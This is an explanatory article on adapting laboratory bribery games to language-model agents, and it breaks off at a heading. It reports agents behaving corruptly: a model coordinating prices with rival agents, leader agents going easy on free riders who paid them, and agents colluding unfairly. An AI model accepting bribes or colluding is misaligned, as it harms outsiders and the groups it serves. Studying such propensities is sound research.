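# Adapting bribery games to language-model agents

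## The original bribery game and what it showed in people

A bribery game is a laboratory experiment in which one player can pay another, who has the power to make a decision, for a favour that harms people outside the exchange. Economists have run such games with human volunteers since the late 1990s. Real bribery is hard to study because the participants have good reason to hide it, whereas in a laboratory researchers can watch the offers, refusals and favours directly. More recently, researchers have given the players' roles to AI agents to see whether they make corrupt deals and why. These studies take their rules and their standard of comparison from the human game.

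### Agents, prompts and game experiments

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text it receives from a person or another program is called the prompt. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act in steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and begins again. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some of these agents now deal with other organisations' agents.

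In a game experiment, participants make choices under fixed rules, and each combination of choices earns each participant a stated sum, which experimenters usually pay in cash in human studies. Because the experimenters set the sums, they can calculate what a purely self-interested player would do and compare that with what people do. A language model can take part because a prompt can include everything a human participant would read, such as the rules, the role and the results of earlier rounds, and the model can give its move in its reply.

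Interest in bribery among agents comes from a wider worry about collusion, in which some parties cooperate at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can collude even when their developers never intended it, since they may learn that colluding is profitable. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a well-known case in a simulated business. The testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

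In bribery, unlike price-fixing, one party holds a position of trust. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents could contribute to a common fund and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) uses the same kind of design with human players. In some of the agent games, members could send the leader private payments. When the leader was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and was told to maximise its own earnings, it fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they offered one. In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, members rarely offered the leader anything.

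Reid and colleagues separate an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it under the conditions of use. Bribery games mostly test propensity, that is, whether and when a model that could make a corrupt deal will make one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on twelve models that could choose to collude after being told explicitly that the advantage was unfair to the other players. Such behaviour can have several causes, however, and a low fine after a payment does not show which one was responsible. Economists had the same difficulty with people and designed their game to deal with it.

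### The rules

In *An Experimental Bribery Game* (1999), Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner described what was, to their knowledge, the first interactive laboratory experiment on corruption. Later writers often cite the 2002 version in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*.

The original bribery game models a firm that wants a licence for some polluting activity and an official on a flat salary who can grant or refuse it. The firm gains a great deal from the licence. The official gains nothing by granting it and has the trouble of justifying the decision to her superiors. A payment can leave both of them better off, but it harms the people who live with the pollution. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so the firm has to trust the official to grant the licence once she has the money.

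The participants heard none of this story. Their instructions spoke only of player 1, player 2 and the options X and Y, though a later repetition that did tell the story gave no significantly different results, as Barr and Serra (2008) note in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery*. Player 1 is the briber and player 2 the official. The amount that the briber offers is the transfer, and the official's choice of Y is the favour. Each round runs as follows, with all sums in talers, the currency of the laboratory:

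1. The briber chooses a transfer, a whole number from 0 to 9. Any transfer above 0 costs him a fee of 2, which he loses even if the official turns the offer down. The fee stands for the cost of making the approach.
2. The official accepts or rejects the transfer. If she accepts, the briber pays the amount and she receives three times as much, with the experimenters supplying the difference. Abbink and colleagues justify the tripling by the different circumstances of the two sides: the same sum means less to a large firm than to a public official.
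3. The official chooses X or Y. X pays 36 to each of them. Y pays 56 to the briber and 30 to the official.
4. If she chooses Y, each of the 16 other participants in the session loses 3.

The loss in the fourth step is the outsider harm, which economists call a negative externality. It applied in two of the three versions of the experiment. Leaving aside what a pair may lose through the choices of other pairs, the payoffs for a round are these, where *t* is the transfer:

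| | Official chooses X | Official chooses Y (the favour) |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | briber 36, official 36 | briber 56, official 30 |
| Transfer rejected | briber 34, official 36 | briber 54, official 30 |
| Transfer accepted | briber 34 − *t*, official 36 + 3*t* | briber 54 − *t*, official 30 + 3*t* |

Suppose the briber offers 6 talers. He pays the fee of 2 and, once the official accepts, another 6, so he is down 8. The experimenters triple the transfer, so she is up 18. If she then chooses Y, he receives 56 and she receives 30, and both finish the round with 48, which is 12 more than each would have had without any dealings. The 16 outsiders lose 3 each, or 48 in total, twice the pair's combined gain of 24. Half of that gain comes from the tripling. The other half is the 14 that the favour adds to the pair's joint income (20 more for the briber, 6 less for the official), minus the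 fee of 2.

If the favour follows, any transfer from 3 to 9 leaves both players with more than 36. A transfer of 2 exactly covers what the favour costs the official. A transfer of 6 stands out because it is the only one that leaves both players with the same final amount.

If every pair in the room makes the same deal, each player loses 3 talers to each of the eight other pairs, 24 in all, and ends with 24 instead of 48. If nobody had dealt, everyone would have ended with 36. Yet each pair still earns more by dealing, whatever the other pairs do, because refusing does not stop the others.

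### Why self-interested players would never get there

The official in this round does better if she keeps the bribe and chooses X. She already has her 18 talers when she chooses, and X pays her 6 more than Y. She would end with 54 talers and the briber with 28.

In a single round, a selfish official would do exactly that. Repetition would not change her choice, even though a disappointed briber can stop paying, because the participants knew from the start that the game would last 30 rounds. Suppose both players care only about their own earnings and each knows this about the other. In round 30, the official earns more from X whatever transfer she has received, and the briber has no later round in which to reward or punish her, so she chooses X. The briber foresees this and transfers 0, since a transfer would cost him at least the fee and bring him nothing. Both players know that round 30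 will go this way whatever they do in round 29, so a favour in round 29 cannot buy a later transfer, and the official again chooses X. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

This argument from the last round back to the first is called backward induction. Abbink and colleagues proved a slightly stronger result: in any Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own, the briber never transfers anything and the official never chooses Y at any point that play actually reaches. Unlike many results about repeated games, this one does not depend on ruling out empty threats. This is because, before any losses from other pairs, the briber can secure 36 in every round by never paying, and the official can secure the same amount by rejecting every transfer and choosing X. Each also gets 36 when no deal takes place,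 so neither can punish the other by pushing them below that amount.

An official who receives 6 and grants the favour earns 48 a round. Cheating gives her 6 more once, but if the briber then stops paying for good, she loses 12 in each later round. In a game without a fixed end, even a selfish official would therefore keep her side of the bargain if a further round were likely enough. The fixed end rules out this explanation for deals in the laboratory, at least in its simplest form, which is why those deals are informative.

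Abbink and colleagues attribute such deals to trust and reciprocity. Reciprocity means returning a favour because the other player was generous, even at a loss to oneself. In this game, an official reciprocates when she gives up 6 talers to repay a transfer that she could simply have kept.

### How Abbink and colleagues ran it

The sessions took place in November 1998 at the University of Bonn. Most participants were students, most commonly of law or economics. The laboratory had 18 seats, enough for nine pairs. The experimenters assigned partners and the roles of briber and official by random draw, and the pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds. Curtains separated the participants. Nobody learned during play what other pairs had done, so each pair counts as a separate observation. At the end, the experimenters paid everyone anonymously in cash. The average payment was 33.22 German marks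 for an hour and a half, considerably more per hour than students normally earned in Bonn.

The experiment had three treatments, each with 18 pairs across two sessions. In the pure reciprocity treatment, the official's choice did not harm outsiders. In the negative externality treatment, each of the 16 participants outside the pair lost 3 talers whenever an official chose Y. The sudden death treatment kept this harm and added a risk of discovery. Each time an official accepted a transfer, whether or not a favour followed, a computer made a random draw with a 0.3% chance of discovery. If discovered, both members of the pair lost everything they had earned in the game and sat out the rest of it, keeping only a small fee for turning up.

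| Treatment | Outsider harm | Risk per accepted transfer | Average transfer | Rounds with Y | Briber's reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reciprocity | none | none | 4.58 | 64.5% | 2.16 |
| Negative externality | 3 for each of 16 others | none | 4.52 | 65.0% | 3.30 |
| Sudden death | 3 for each of 16 others | 0.3% | 2.93 | 43.8% | 3.43 |

### Deals without contracts

Deals were common, contrary to the prediction for selfish players. When there was no risk of disqualification, officials granted the favour in about two-thirds of rounds, and the most common transfer was 6. Abbink and colleagues suggest that 6 was popular because it produces an equal split.

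Pairs differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. In the pure reciprocity treatment, one official never chose Y and two chose it in every round. These differences were mainly linked to money. The more a briber transferred on average, the more often his official granted the favour. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 in the pure reciprocity treatment, 0.94 with outsider harm and 0.93 with the added risk. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by transfers and by favours gave the same order. Within individual rounds, too, officials typically chose X after a small transfer or none, and Y after a fairly large one.

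Bribers, for their part, could respond to what the official had done in the previous round. To measure this, Abbink and colleagues took each briber's average transfer in rounds that followed a Y and subtracted his average transfer in rounds that followed an X:

*R* = (average transfer after Y) − (average transfer after X)

A briber who sends 6 on average after a favour and 3 after a refusal has an *R* of 3, while one who ignores the official's last choice has an *R* of about 0. *R* averaged 2.16 in the treatment without harm to outsiders and 3.30 and 3.43 in the two with it, all significantly above zero. The evidence that bribers reacted more strongly when outsiders were harmed is modest, and Abbink and colleagues say they have no entirely convincing explanation for the difference.

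*R* can be computed for a briber only if the official chose both X and Y at least once in the first 29 rounds. This excludes at least three of the 18 pairs in the pure reciprocity treatment, including the two steadiest corrupt partnerships.

A high *R* also doesn't show that the briber was grateful. A briber who felt nothing toward the official and only wanted more favours might also pay after Y and hold back after X. Officials, too, may have granted favours to keep the transfers coming. The backward induction argument rules out such calculation only between players who are selfish, think the game through to the end and expect the same of each other. An official who believes that her briber repays kindness can have purely selfish reasons to be kind in round 5.

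Two findings suggest that calculation of this sort played some part. First, transfers and favours rose over roughly the first ten rounds, held steady, and then fell in the last few. The approaching end of the game gives people a reason to stop if they are protecting future income, but not if they repay generosity for its own sake. Second, when Abbink (1999, later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*) repeated the game with partners re-matched at random in every round, so that there was no relationship to protect, both transfers and harmful choices fell significantly. The fixed-pair game therefore probably mixes strict reciprocity with investment in a partnership, and its averages alone are not enough to separate the two.

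### A small risk of losing everything

The threat of disqualification lowered the average transfer by about 35% compared with the other two treatments, and reduced favours from 65% of rounds to 44%. In 44.8% of rounds the pair did what the theory predicts for selfish players, with no transfer and a choice of X. Officials also rejected more offers, including offers of 6 or more that would have paid them well.

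The risk of disqualification should hardly have mattered. A pair that exchanged a transfer in all 30 rounds faced a total probability of disqualification of 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 8.6%. A risk-neutral player would accept that if the deals raised his or her earnings by more than 9.4%, and a steady exchange at a transfer of 6 raised them by at least a third. In the experiment, the draw disqualified only one pair. Participants avoided the risk even though they tended to underestimate it. After the game, Abbink and colleagues asked them to estimate the total risk for various numbers of rounds and probabilities per round, with small rewards for good answers. Of the 27 questionnaires analysed, 24 contained more underestimates than overestimates.

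### Harm that seemed not to matter

The most surprising result is that harm to others made almost no difference to bribery. When a favour began to cost 16 other people 3 talers each, transfers went from 4.58 to 4.52 and favours from 64.5% of rounds to 65.0%. Play also followed much the same course over the 30 rounds. Abbink and colleagues therefore doubted the value of campaigns that appeal to officials' conscience about the damage bribery does, and recommended stressing the danger of getting caught.

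The evidence for that lesson is weaker than the near-identical averages make it look. Each treatment had only 18 pairs, and the pairs varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in favours extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. The disqualification risk had an effect of 21 points, and a real concern for outsiders with half that effect could easily have gone undetected.

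Barr and Serra also object that the outsiders who lost money were the other bribers and officials in the room, who could inflict the same loss in return. A participant who expected the other eight pairs to trade favours had little reason to spare them. Barr and Serra ran a one-round game in which the victims could do nothing. When they raised the harm per bribe from 1 unit to 4, the share of bribers who offered nothing rose from 13% to 37%, and the share of officials who refused every possible bribe rose from 7% to 29%. However, an official who accepted a bribe in this game granted the favour automatically, so neither side had to trust the other or had any kindness to repay. Comparing it with the Bonn experiment therefore cannot establish which of these differences let concern for outsiders affect behaviour.

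## Rebuilding the game for agents

The Bonn game depended on things that a language model lacks. Its participants wanted the money, disliked the risk of losing it, and knew that the people they harmed were sitting behind the other curtains. A designer who copies every figure from the payoff table into an agent's prompt can still end up with a different experiment, because the cash, the disqualification and the victims now exist only as text. Each needs a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change what the agents do.

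### What the points are worth

Economists pay participants in cash so that they will care about the score without being told to. With an agent, the usual substitute is a goal in the prompt. Baltaji and Varshney gave every agent the goal "Maximize your own total earnings across all rounds." This gives the points a definite value, so the calculations for a selfish player apply again. But it also tells the agent to be selfish, so an agent that takes a bribe may only be following the instruction, whereas a student in Bonn who took one had decided for himself that the money mattered more than other people's losses.

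Leaving the goal out also causes a problem, because the model then has to infer what the points are for. One model might infer that the experimenters want a fair split and another that they want a high score, and the two would behave differently for that reason alone. A study can include both versions as separate conditions that differ only in whether they state the goal.

A third possibility is to tie the points to something outside the game. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a fifty-fifty gamble. The tokens had no consequence in some prompts, while in others the final number determined how many extra processor cores an AI system would get, how strongly its later replies would be steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person would receive, at 10 dollars a token. Eight of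 the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Choices changed reliably in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those changes were toward the sure amount. Even when the tokens had no consequence, five models chose differently depending on whether the tokens were for themselves, another AI or a person, and none of the five took more risk for a person than for itself or another AI.

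These gambles had no second player and no victim, so their results can't be used to predict who will take a bribe. But they suggest that designers should fix and report who receives the points. In a bribery game, the recipient also affects whether the payment is really a bribe. A bribe enriches the official at the expense of the people she serves, but if all of an agent's earnings go to its employer, an accepted payment looks more like a fee.

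The size of the payoffs also affects how models play, even though multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points. The same change in scale often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, so averaging across models hid much of the effect.

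At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. So a line in the prompt about goals or character may not have its intended effect at every scale. The largest changes came at the low end, which is a reason to use whole numbers well above 1. A designer can also repeat part of the study in other units. In the Bonn game, the payoffs, the fee and the permitted transfers would all be multiplied by the same factor, so that X gives each player 360 and the briber chooses among 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90.

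### What happens to those who are caught

A disqualified participant in Bonn lost the evening's earnings. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to delete its points and end the game. This preserves the payoff calculations, but the penalty is weaker because an agent has no wasted evening to regret.

A selfish player has little reason to worry about the lottery. If a pair trades a transfer of 6 for a favour in all 30 rounds and no other pair deals, each member earns 1,440 talers. A 0.3% chance of losing all of it costs about 4 talers per accepted transfer, while the official gains 12. A model that goes by expected value should therefore accept, though a more cautious one may not. In the gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed close to expected value when the stakes were plain tokens, while Claude Opus 5 gave up some expected value for certainty. A difference between two models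 in a game with a lottery could therefore come from their attitudes to risk rather than to corruption. However, these gambles all had even odds, and models may treat a 0.3% chance differently.

One way to avoid this is to replace the lottery with a fixed charge. In the human game in *Framing effects on bribery behaviour*, the briber paid a fixed charge for making an offer, and the official paid the same amount for accepting one. The charge represented the expected penalty. In the Bonn game, a charge of 4 talers would represent the expected penalty for a steady exchange.

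A fixed charge also removes the suggestion of wrongdoing, which may explain much of the penalty's effect on people. For *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility*, van Veldhuizen (2012) ran a close variant of the Bonn game with and without the 0.3% risk of disqualification. In the last 15 of 25 rounds, well-paid officials accepted 38% of offers with the risk and 79% without it, while badly paid officials accepted 91% and 97%. The draw disqualified nobody across the 120 bribes completed in the version with the risk, so officials were reacting to the announced risk. Van Veldhuizen suggests that monitoring may signal to officials that taking the money is wrong. A sentence about getting caught could give a model the same hint, so it is safer to leave the penalty out of the main arm and add it in a second one.

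If designers keep the lottery, the averages for later rounds will drift toward honesty even if no agent changes its behavior, because the draw never removes an honest pair. Small human studies could ignore this problem, but if 1,000 pairs of agents exchange transfers in all 30 rounds, the draw will remove about 86 of them before the end. Experimenters can avoid this drift by making all the draws after the last round and telling the players in advance that they will do so.

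### Who bears the harm

In Bonn the victims were the other bribers and officials, who could do the same damage in return. In *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption*, Abbink (2002) replaced them with people who took no part in the game. Each session had six pairs and 12 "workers", who evaluated transcripts for later research while the others played. Every favour cost each worker 4 talers, or 48 in all, the same total as in Bonn. Abbink gave the workers a useful job so that nobody could excuse the damage by thinking the work worthless.

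He also varied the workers' wages, paying them either less or more than any official who stayed in the game could earn. Officials granted the favour in 34% of rounds with poor workers and 36% with rich ones. Both figures are below the 44% from the Bonn treatment with the same risk of disqualification. The gap is weak evidence that helpless victims made officials more careful, because there were only 12 pairs per condition and the comparison is between separate experiments.

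van Veldhuizen moved the harm out of the laboratory. At the start of each session he set aside 50 euros for a charity, and every favour took 30 cents from it. His argument was that a participant who expects others to be corrupt may feel that they deserve to lose money, whereas few people would approve of taking it from a good cause. He also let the participants nominate the charity, to reduce the chance that somebody would not care about it.

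This argument is stronger for agents. If the victims are other pairs, they are copies of a model, and their points have no use outside the game. Passive workers would exist only as a number in the prompt unless the experimenters hired some. A charity can lose money whoever is playing, so the sentence about harm is true. The model cannot check the claim and may treat it as part of a story, but that applies to any victim. The expense is manageable. At 30 cents a favour, 1,000 games with 12 favours each would put 3,600 euros at stake, and a designer can reduce this by paying out on a random sample of games and saying so in the prompt.

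Other human games build the harm into the official's task. In *When and Why Contexts Predict Unethical Behavior*, the official divides 1,000 points among five applicants, so any extra points for the briber come from the other applicants. In *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, the official awards a contract to one of two firms, and a citizen's income depends on how well the winning firm performed. These games have the advantage of resembling tasks that agents may well face, but a model might choose the worse firm because it misjudged the two, and that error would look like corruption.

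Whichever victim the designer chooses, the study also needs a control condition in which bribery harms no one, as in the Bonn experiment. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agents took the victim into account.

### How long the game lasts and what the agent sees

A known final round is useful because a favour in that round cannot lead to a later transfer. Hiding the end removes this test, but it also prevents the agents from reasoning backward from the last round. Assigning new partners every round removes the relationship altogether. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, used a compromise with human players. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, but the software reshuffled the players' labels each round, so an official could not reward or punish a particular person for earlier behaviour.

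Human players remember earlier rounds, but a model has access to them only if the software includes them in its prompt, so the designer has to decide how much history to include. Between rounds, van Veldhuizen's screen displayed the results of all the pair's earlier rounds, and a prompt can include the same table. The amount of history can affect the result. Baltaji and Varshney cite work by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who found that agents colluded less when the experimenters restricted the interaction history available to them.

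Designers also have to decide whether the agent should see its own earlier reasoning. An agent that reads in round 10 the plan it wrote in round 2 may stick to it, while one that sees only past moves has to work out a policy again. Baltaji and Varshney gave the agent past moves, payoffs and any notes, newest first, but not its earlier reasoning. This record is closer to what van Veldhuizen's screen showed than to what a person would remember.

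### Whether the favour costs the official anything

In the Bonn game the favour cost the official 6 talers, which gives a selfish official a reason to refuse. A favour in the last round is therefore evidence that she is not purely selfish. Without the cost, a selfish official who already had the money would be indifferent between X and Y, and something as minor as the order of the options in the prompt could decide her choice.

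Leniency can also save the official money. In Freidin and colleagues' game, the official could fine citizens who contributed too little to a common fund, but she paid 2 points for each citizen she fined. A purely selfish official would therefore have let everyone off, with or without a bribe.

A cost in the game can affect a model's choices only if the model understands it. In one of the games in *SocialGym* (2026), merchants carry bags past a Sheriff, who decides which to inspect, and a merchant can offer a bribe to have a bag passed. Among 1,620 bags, 85% of those with a bribe contained contraband, compared with 29% of the others. The models playing Sheriff nevertheless inspected the two kinds at almost the same rate, 53% and 55%. The two most successful Sheriffs, both small models, inspected most of the bribed bags. A Sheriff that passes a bribed bag may have done so in return for the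 bribe, or it may not have realised that the bribe suggested contraband. Studies with people address this problem by asking questions before play to check that participants understand the game. Similarly, researchers can ask a model to work out the payoffs for several outcomes, preferably in a separate conversation so that the exercise doesn't influence the game.

### The human game behind the fullest conversion

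The most extensive bribery study with agents so far adapts a group game rather than the Bonn game. Muthukrishna and three colleagues published the original experiment in 2017. In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes a bribe in this game as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation in a larger group.

The bribery game is based on the public goods game. Each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool and divide it equally among all players, regardless of what each contributed. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing and still taking a share of the pool, which economists call free riding. When people play this repeatedly, contributions tend to fall toward zero. One remedy is to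 appoint a leader who can fine free riders.

Muthukrishna and colleagues then allowed players to offer points to the leader as well as to the pool. For each player, the leader could accept the offer, impose a fine, or do neither, so a player whose offer was accepted could not be fined. The researchers made the options exclusive for simplicity, and because earlier research suggested that a bribe would lose much of its influence if the leader could take it and still punish. A fixed tax funded the fines, so the leader lost nothing personally by imposing them. The computer picked a new leader at random each round to prevent reputations from forming, and the players did not know when the game would end.

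The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.6 points in some groups (a high return) and 0.3 in others (a low return). Each tax point the leader spent took 1 point from the punished player in some groups and 3 points in others. The instructions used neutral language, and the experimenters paid participants in cash.

Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%, or 1.4 points a round. Without bribery, leaders who could impose heavier fines were better able to raise contributions when returns were low. When bribery was possible, the power to impose heavier fines roughly doubled the odds that a leader accepted a bribe, and it reduced contributions in the low-return groups. Muthukrishna's explanation is that a powerful leader can demand a payment from everyone, and the payments add up to more than the leader's share of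 the pool.

The experimenters also tested two kinds of disclosure. Partial disclosure showed players what the leader had contributed, and full disclosure showed them everyone's contributions and offers (without names) along with the leader's decisions. Both raised contributions where leaders were strong or returns high, though never to the level of the game without bribery. Where leaders were weak and returns low, players learned mainly that hardly anyone was contributing, and full disclosure had no effect while partial disclosure lowered contributions further.

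### How Baltaji and Varshney adapted it

Baltaji and Varshney used groups of five, 15 rounds and one leader for the whole game, and announced the number of rounds in the prompt. Within a group, every agent ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In the terms of the Bonn game, the leader is the official, a member who pays the leader is the briber, and the favour is a lower fine. Each round has three steps:

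1. All five agents divide 10 new points between the common pool and their own account. Where the rules allow payments, members can also offer points to the leader or to each other, with a short note attached. The leader can only contribute or keep.
2. The leader sees everyone's contribution and accepts or rejects each offer. A rejected offer costs the sender nothing.
3. The leader chooses a fine for each member, within a budget that starts afresh every round. The fines leave the game, so nobody receives them.

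An agent's payoff for the round is

*π* = 10 − *c* + *ρC* − (payments made) + (payments received) − *f*

where *c* is its own contribution, *C* the total in the pool, *ρ* the return that each player gets on every point in the pool, and *f* the fine. Payments count only once the recipient has accepted them. The leader has the same formula with *f* = 0. Baltaji and Varshney set *ρ* at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the leader's budget for fines at a basic level or three times as much.

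Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and the other four agents contribute everything. A member who also contributes everything earns 25. One who contributes nothing, offers nothing and gets a fine of 8 earns 10 + 20 − 8 = 22. One who contributes nothing, pays the leader 1 point and gets a fine of 2 earns 10 + 20 − 1 − 2 = 27. So cooperating earns more than free riding if the fine is heavy, but less if a small payment can reduce it. Each of the other four agents, including the leader, loses 5 points from the missing contribution, and the leader gets back only 1. The leader chooses the fines after this loss has happened.

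All the leaders were told to maximise their own earnings. One third had only this goal. Another third also had a responsibility to maximise the group's combined earnings, and the rest had the same responsibility plus an instruction to put the group first if the two conflicted. Even in this last version, the instruction to maximise the leader's own earnings still came at the end, under the heading "YOUR GOAL". A leader in this version that took a payment and spared the payer had received conflicting instructions, although it had also been told which took priority.

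The experimenters used three sets of rules. In the first, leaders could fine members but nobody could make payments. The second added payments. The third kept payments and replaced one member with a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. The experimenters tested each set with and without disclosure, a public record of all contributions, offers to the leader, acceptances and fines. With three leader prompts, three rates of return, two budgets, two models and 20 repetitions of each combination, this made 4,320 games.

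### What the agents did

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were much gentler with free riders who offered them something. Without disclosure, the average fines were these:

| Leader's instructions | Free rider offered nothing | Free rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Telling the leader to care about the group reduced fines for everyone but left the relative advantage of paying about as large as before. Members appeared to learn from this advantage. Under leaders who had only their own earnings to consider, members who had offered a payment and escaped a fine paid and free rode again in the next round about 75% of the time. When the leader declined an offer, the member's next contribution rose by 2.9 points on average.

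The comparison of fines has a weakness because members chose whether to pay. If some leaders are lenient, their members learn that they can safely pay and free ride, and do so more often. Free riders who pay would then be concentrated under lenient leaders, and the table would show a gap in fines even if no leader responded to payments. This sorting is unlikely to produce a fourfold difference alone, but it could exaggerate the gap.

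Bribes were also rare. In the games with the scripted free rider and no disclosure, ordinary GPT-5.6 Luna members offered the leader an average of 0.05 points a round when the leader had only its own earnings to consider, and less under the other two prompts. The smallest possible offer was 1 point, so members made an offer in at most one decision in 20. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members almost never offered anything, and leaders with a responsibility to the group tended to impose heavier fines on the few who did.

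Group earnings nevertheless fell in both models once payments were possible. The next table shows the five agents' average combined earnings per round. A group that contributed nothing and paid no fines would earn 50, and one that contributed everything would average 125 across the three rates of return.

| Model and leader's instructions | Fines only | Payments allowed | Scripted free rider | Fines only, disclosed | Payments, disclosed | Free rider, disclosed |
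|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 78.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 88.6 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 56.5 |
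| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 56.2 |

In the first row, allowing payments lowered earnings by 8.4%, or by 18% if we count only earnings above the 50 points that a group gets without cooperating. The two other GPT-5.6 Luna losses without disclosure are less certain, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.027 among 36 such comparisons. For Claude Haiku 5.5, only the groups whose leaders had no responsibility to the group had a significant loss, which was 11.5% without disclosure. Bribes cannot explain that loss because members of these groups hardly ever paid. Baltaji and Varshney point to heavier fines and lower contributions. Besides allowing bribes, the rule change let members send points and notes to one another.

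The Claude Haiku 5.5 groups did worst when their leader was told to put the group first. Members contributed about 2 of their 10 points, compared with 6 under leaders that had only their own earnings to consider. This may be because a fine destroys points, so a leader that looks only at the current round protects the group's total by fining nobody.

The scripted free rider reduced earnings in every row, though not significantly for Claude Haiku 5.5 with the group first and no disclosure. Some of the loss is unavoidable because one member has stopped contributing. If an average member gives *c* points and everyone else plays as before, replacing that member with a free rider lowers the group's earnings by (*ρ* − 0.2)*c* per player. The actual loss was larger in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 2.3 to 16.5 percentage points of earnings.

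Disclosure mostly failed to help. When all members were free to choose, it lowered earnings by 7.3% under GPT-5.6 Luna leaders with only their own earnings to consider and raised them by 9.1% under Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders who put the group first. The other four differences were small enough to be due to chance. With the scripted free rider present, disclosure significantly lowered earnings in five of the six cases. Under GPT-5.6 Luna leaders with only their own earnings to consider, average contributions fell by half, from 6.3 to 3.2 points, and members' offers to the leader increased ninefold. Members could now see a free rider paying a point and often going unpunished. But they could also see everyone else's contributions and all fines, and Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences.

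This resembles the human result but does not reproduce it. In the 2017 experiment, publicity failed only when leaders were weak and returns were low. Baltaji and Varshney varied both leaders' power and returns but reported averages across them, so it is unclear whether agents follow the same pattern.

### How far it is from the original

| | Bonn game | Muthukrishna and colleagues | Baltaji and Varshney |
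|---|---|---|---|
| Players | a briber and an official | 4 to 7 people, one of them leader | 5 agents, one of them leader |
| The favour | option Y | no fine | a lower fine or none |
| Who loses by it | 16 participants outside the pair | the group | the group |
| Direct cost of the favour to the official | 6 talers | none | none |
| After accepting a payment | can still refuse the favour | cannot fine the payer | can still fine the payer |
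| Risk of discovery | 0.3% in one treatment | none | none |
| Rounds | 30, announced | ten or more, end unknown | 15, announced |
| Official | same throughout | new each round | same throughout |
| Incentive | cash | cash | a goal in the prompt |

The agents' game is closer to the Bonn game than to its direct model in that a leader can accept a payment and still fine the payer. The briber therefore has to trust the leader, and the experimenters can observe acceptance and leniency separately. The long relationship with a single leader also comes from the Bonn game.

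The other differences make the game a weaker test of corruption. Nobody outside the group loses anything, so it cannot test whether a model would sell a favour that harms strangers. Leniency doesn't directly reduce the leader's payoff either. A leader may lose later if free riding spreads, but in round 15 a selfish leader has no reason either to fine anyone or to refrain. A low fine after a payment could therefore come from reciprocity, indifference, or reading the offer as a request.

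The leader's power also has few limits. As long as the budget allows, the leader can fine even members who have contributed everything. Freidin and colleagues found that, among people, the option of bribery lowered contributions when officials could fine anyone, but not when they could take no more than a citizen had withheld from the common fund. Contributions were lowest where citizens could bribe and officials could fine without that limit, nearly 4 points below the average of about 10 in groups with the limit and no bribery. In these lowest-contributing groups, officials also fined generous contributors who offered no bribe more heavily than those who did.

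Small changes to the game could restore most of what is missing. If leaders lost 2 points for every free rider they let off, a payment of 3 would still leave both sides better off, but a selfish leader would keep the payment and impose the fine anyway. Deducting money from a charity for each free rider let off would add a victim outside the game. The design also needs a second scripted player that free rides but pays no bribe. The existing one does both, so the drop in earnings after it arrives cannot be attributed to the bribe.

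## Checking whether the model is reciting a published result

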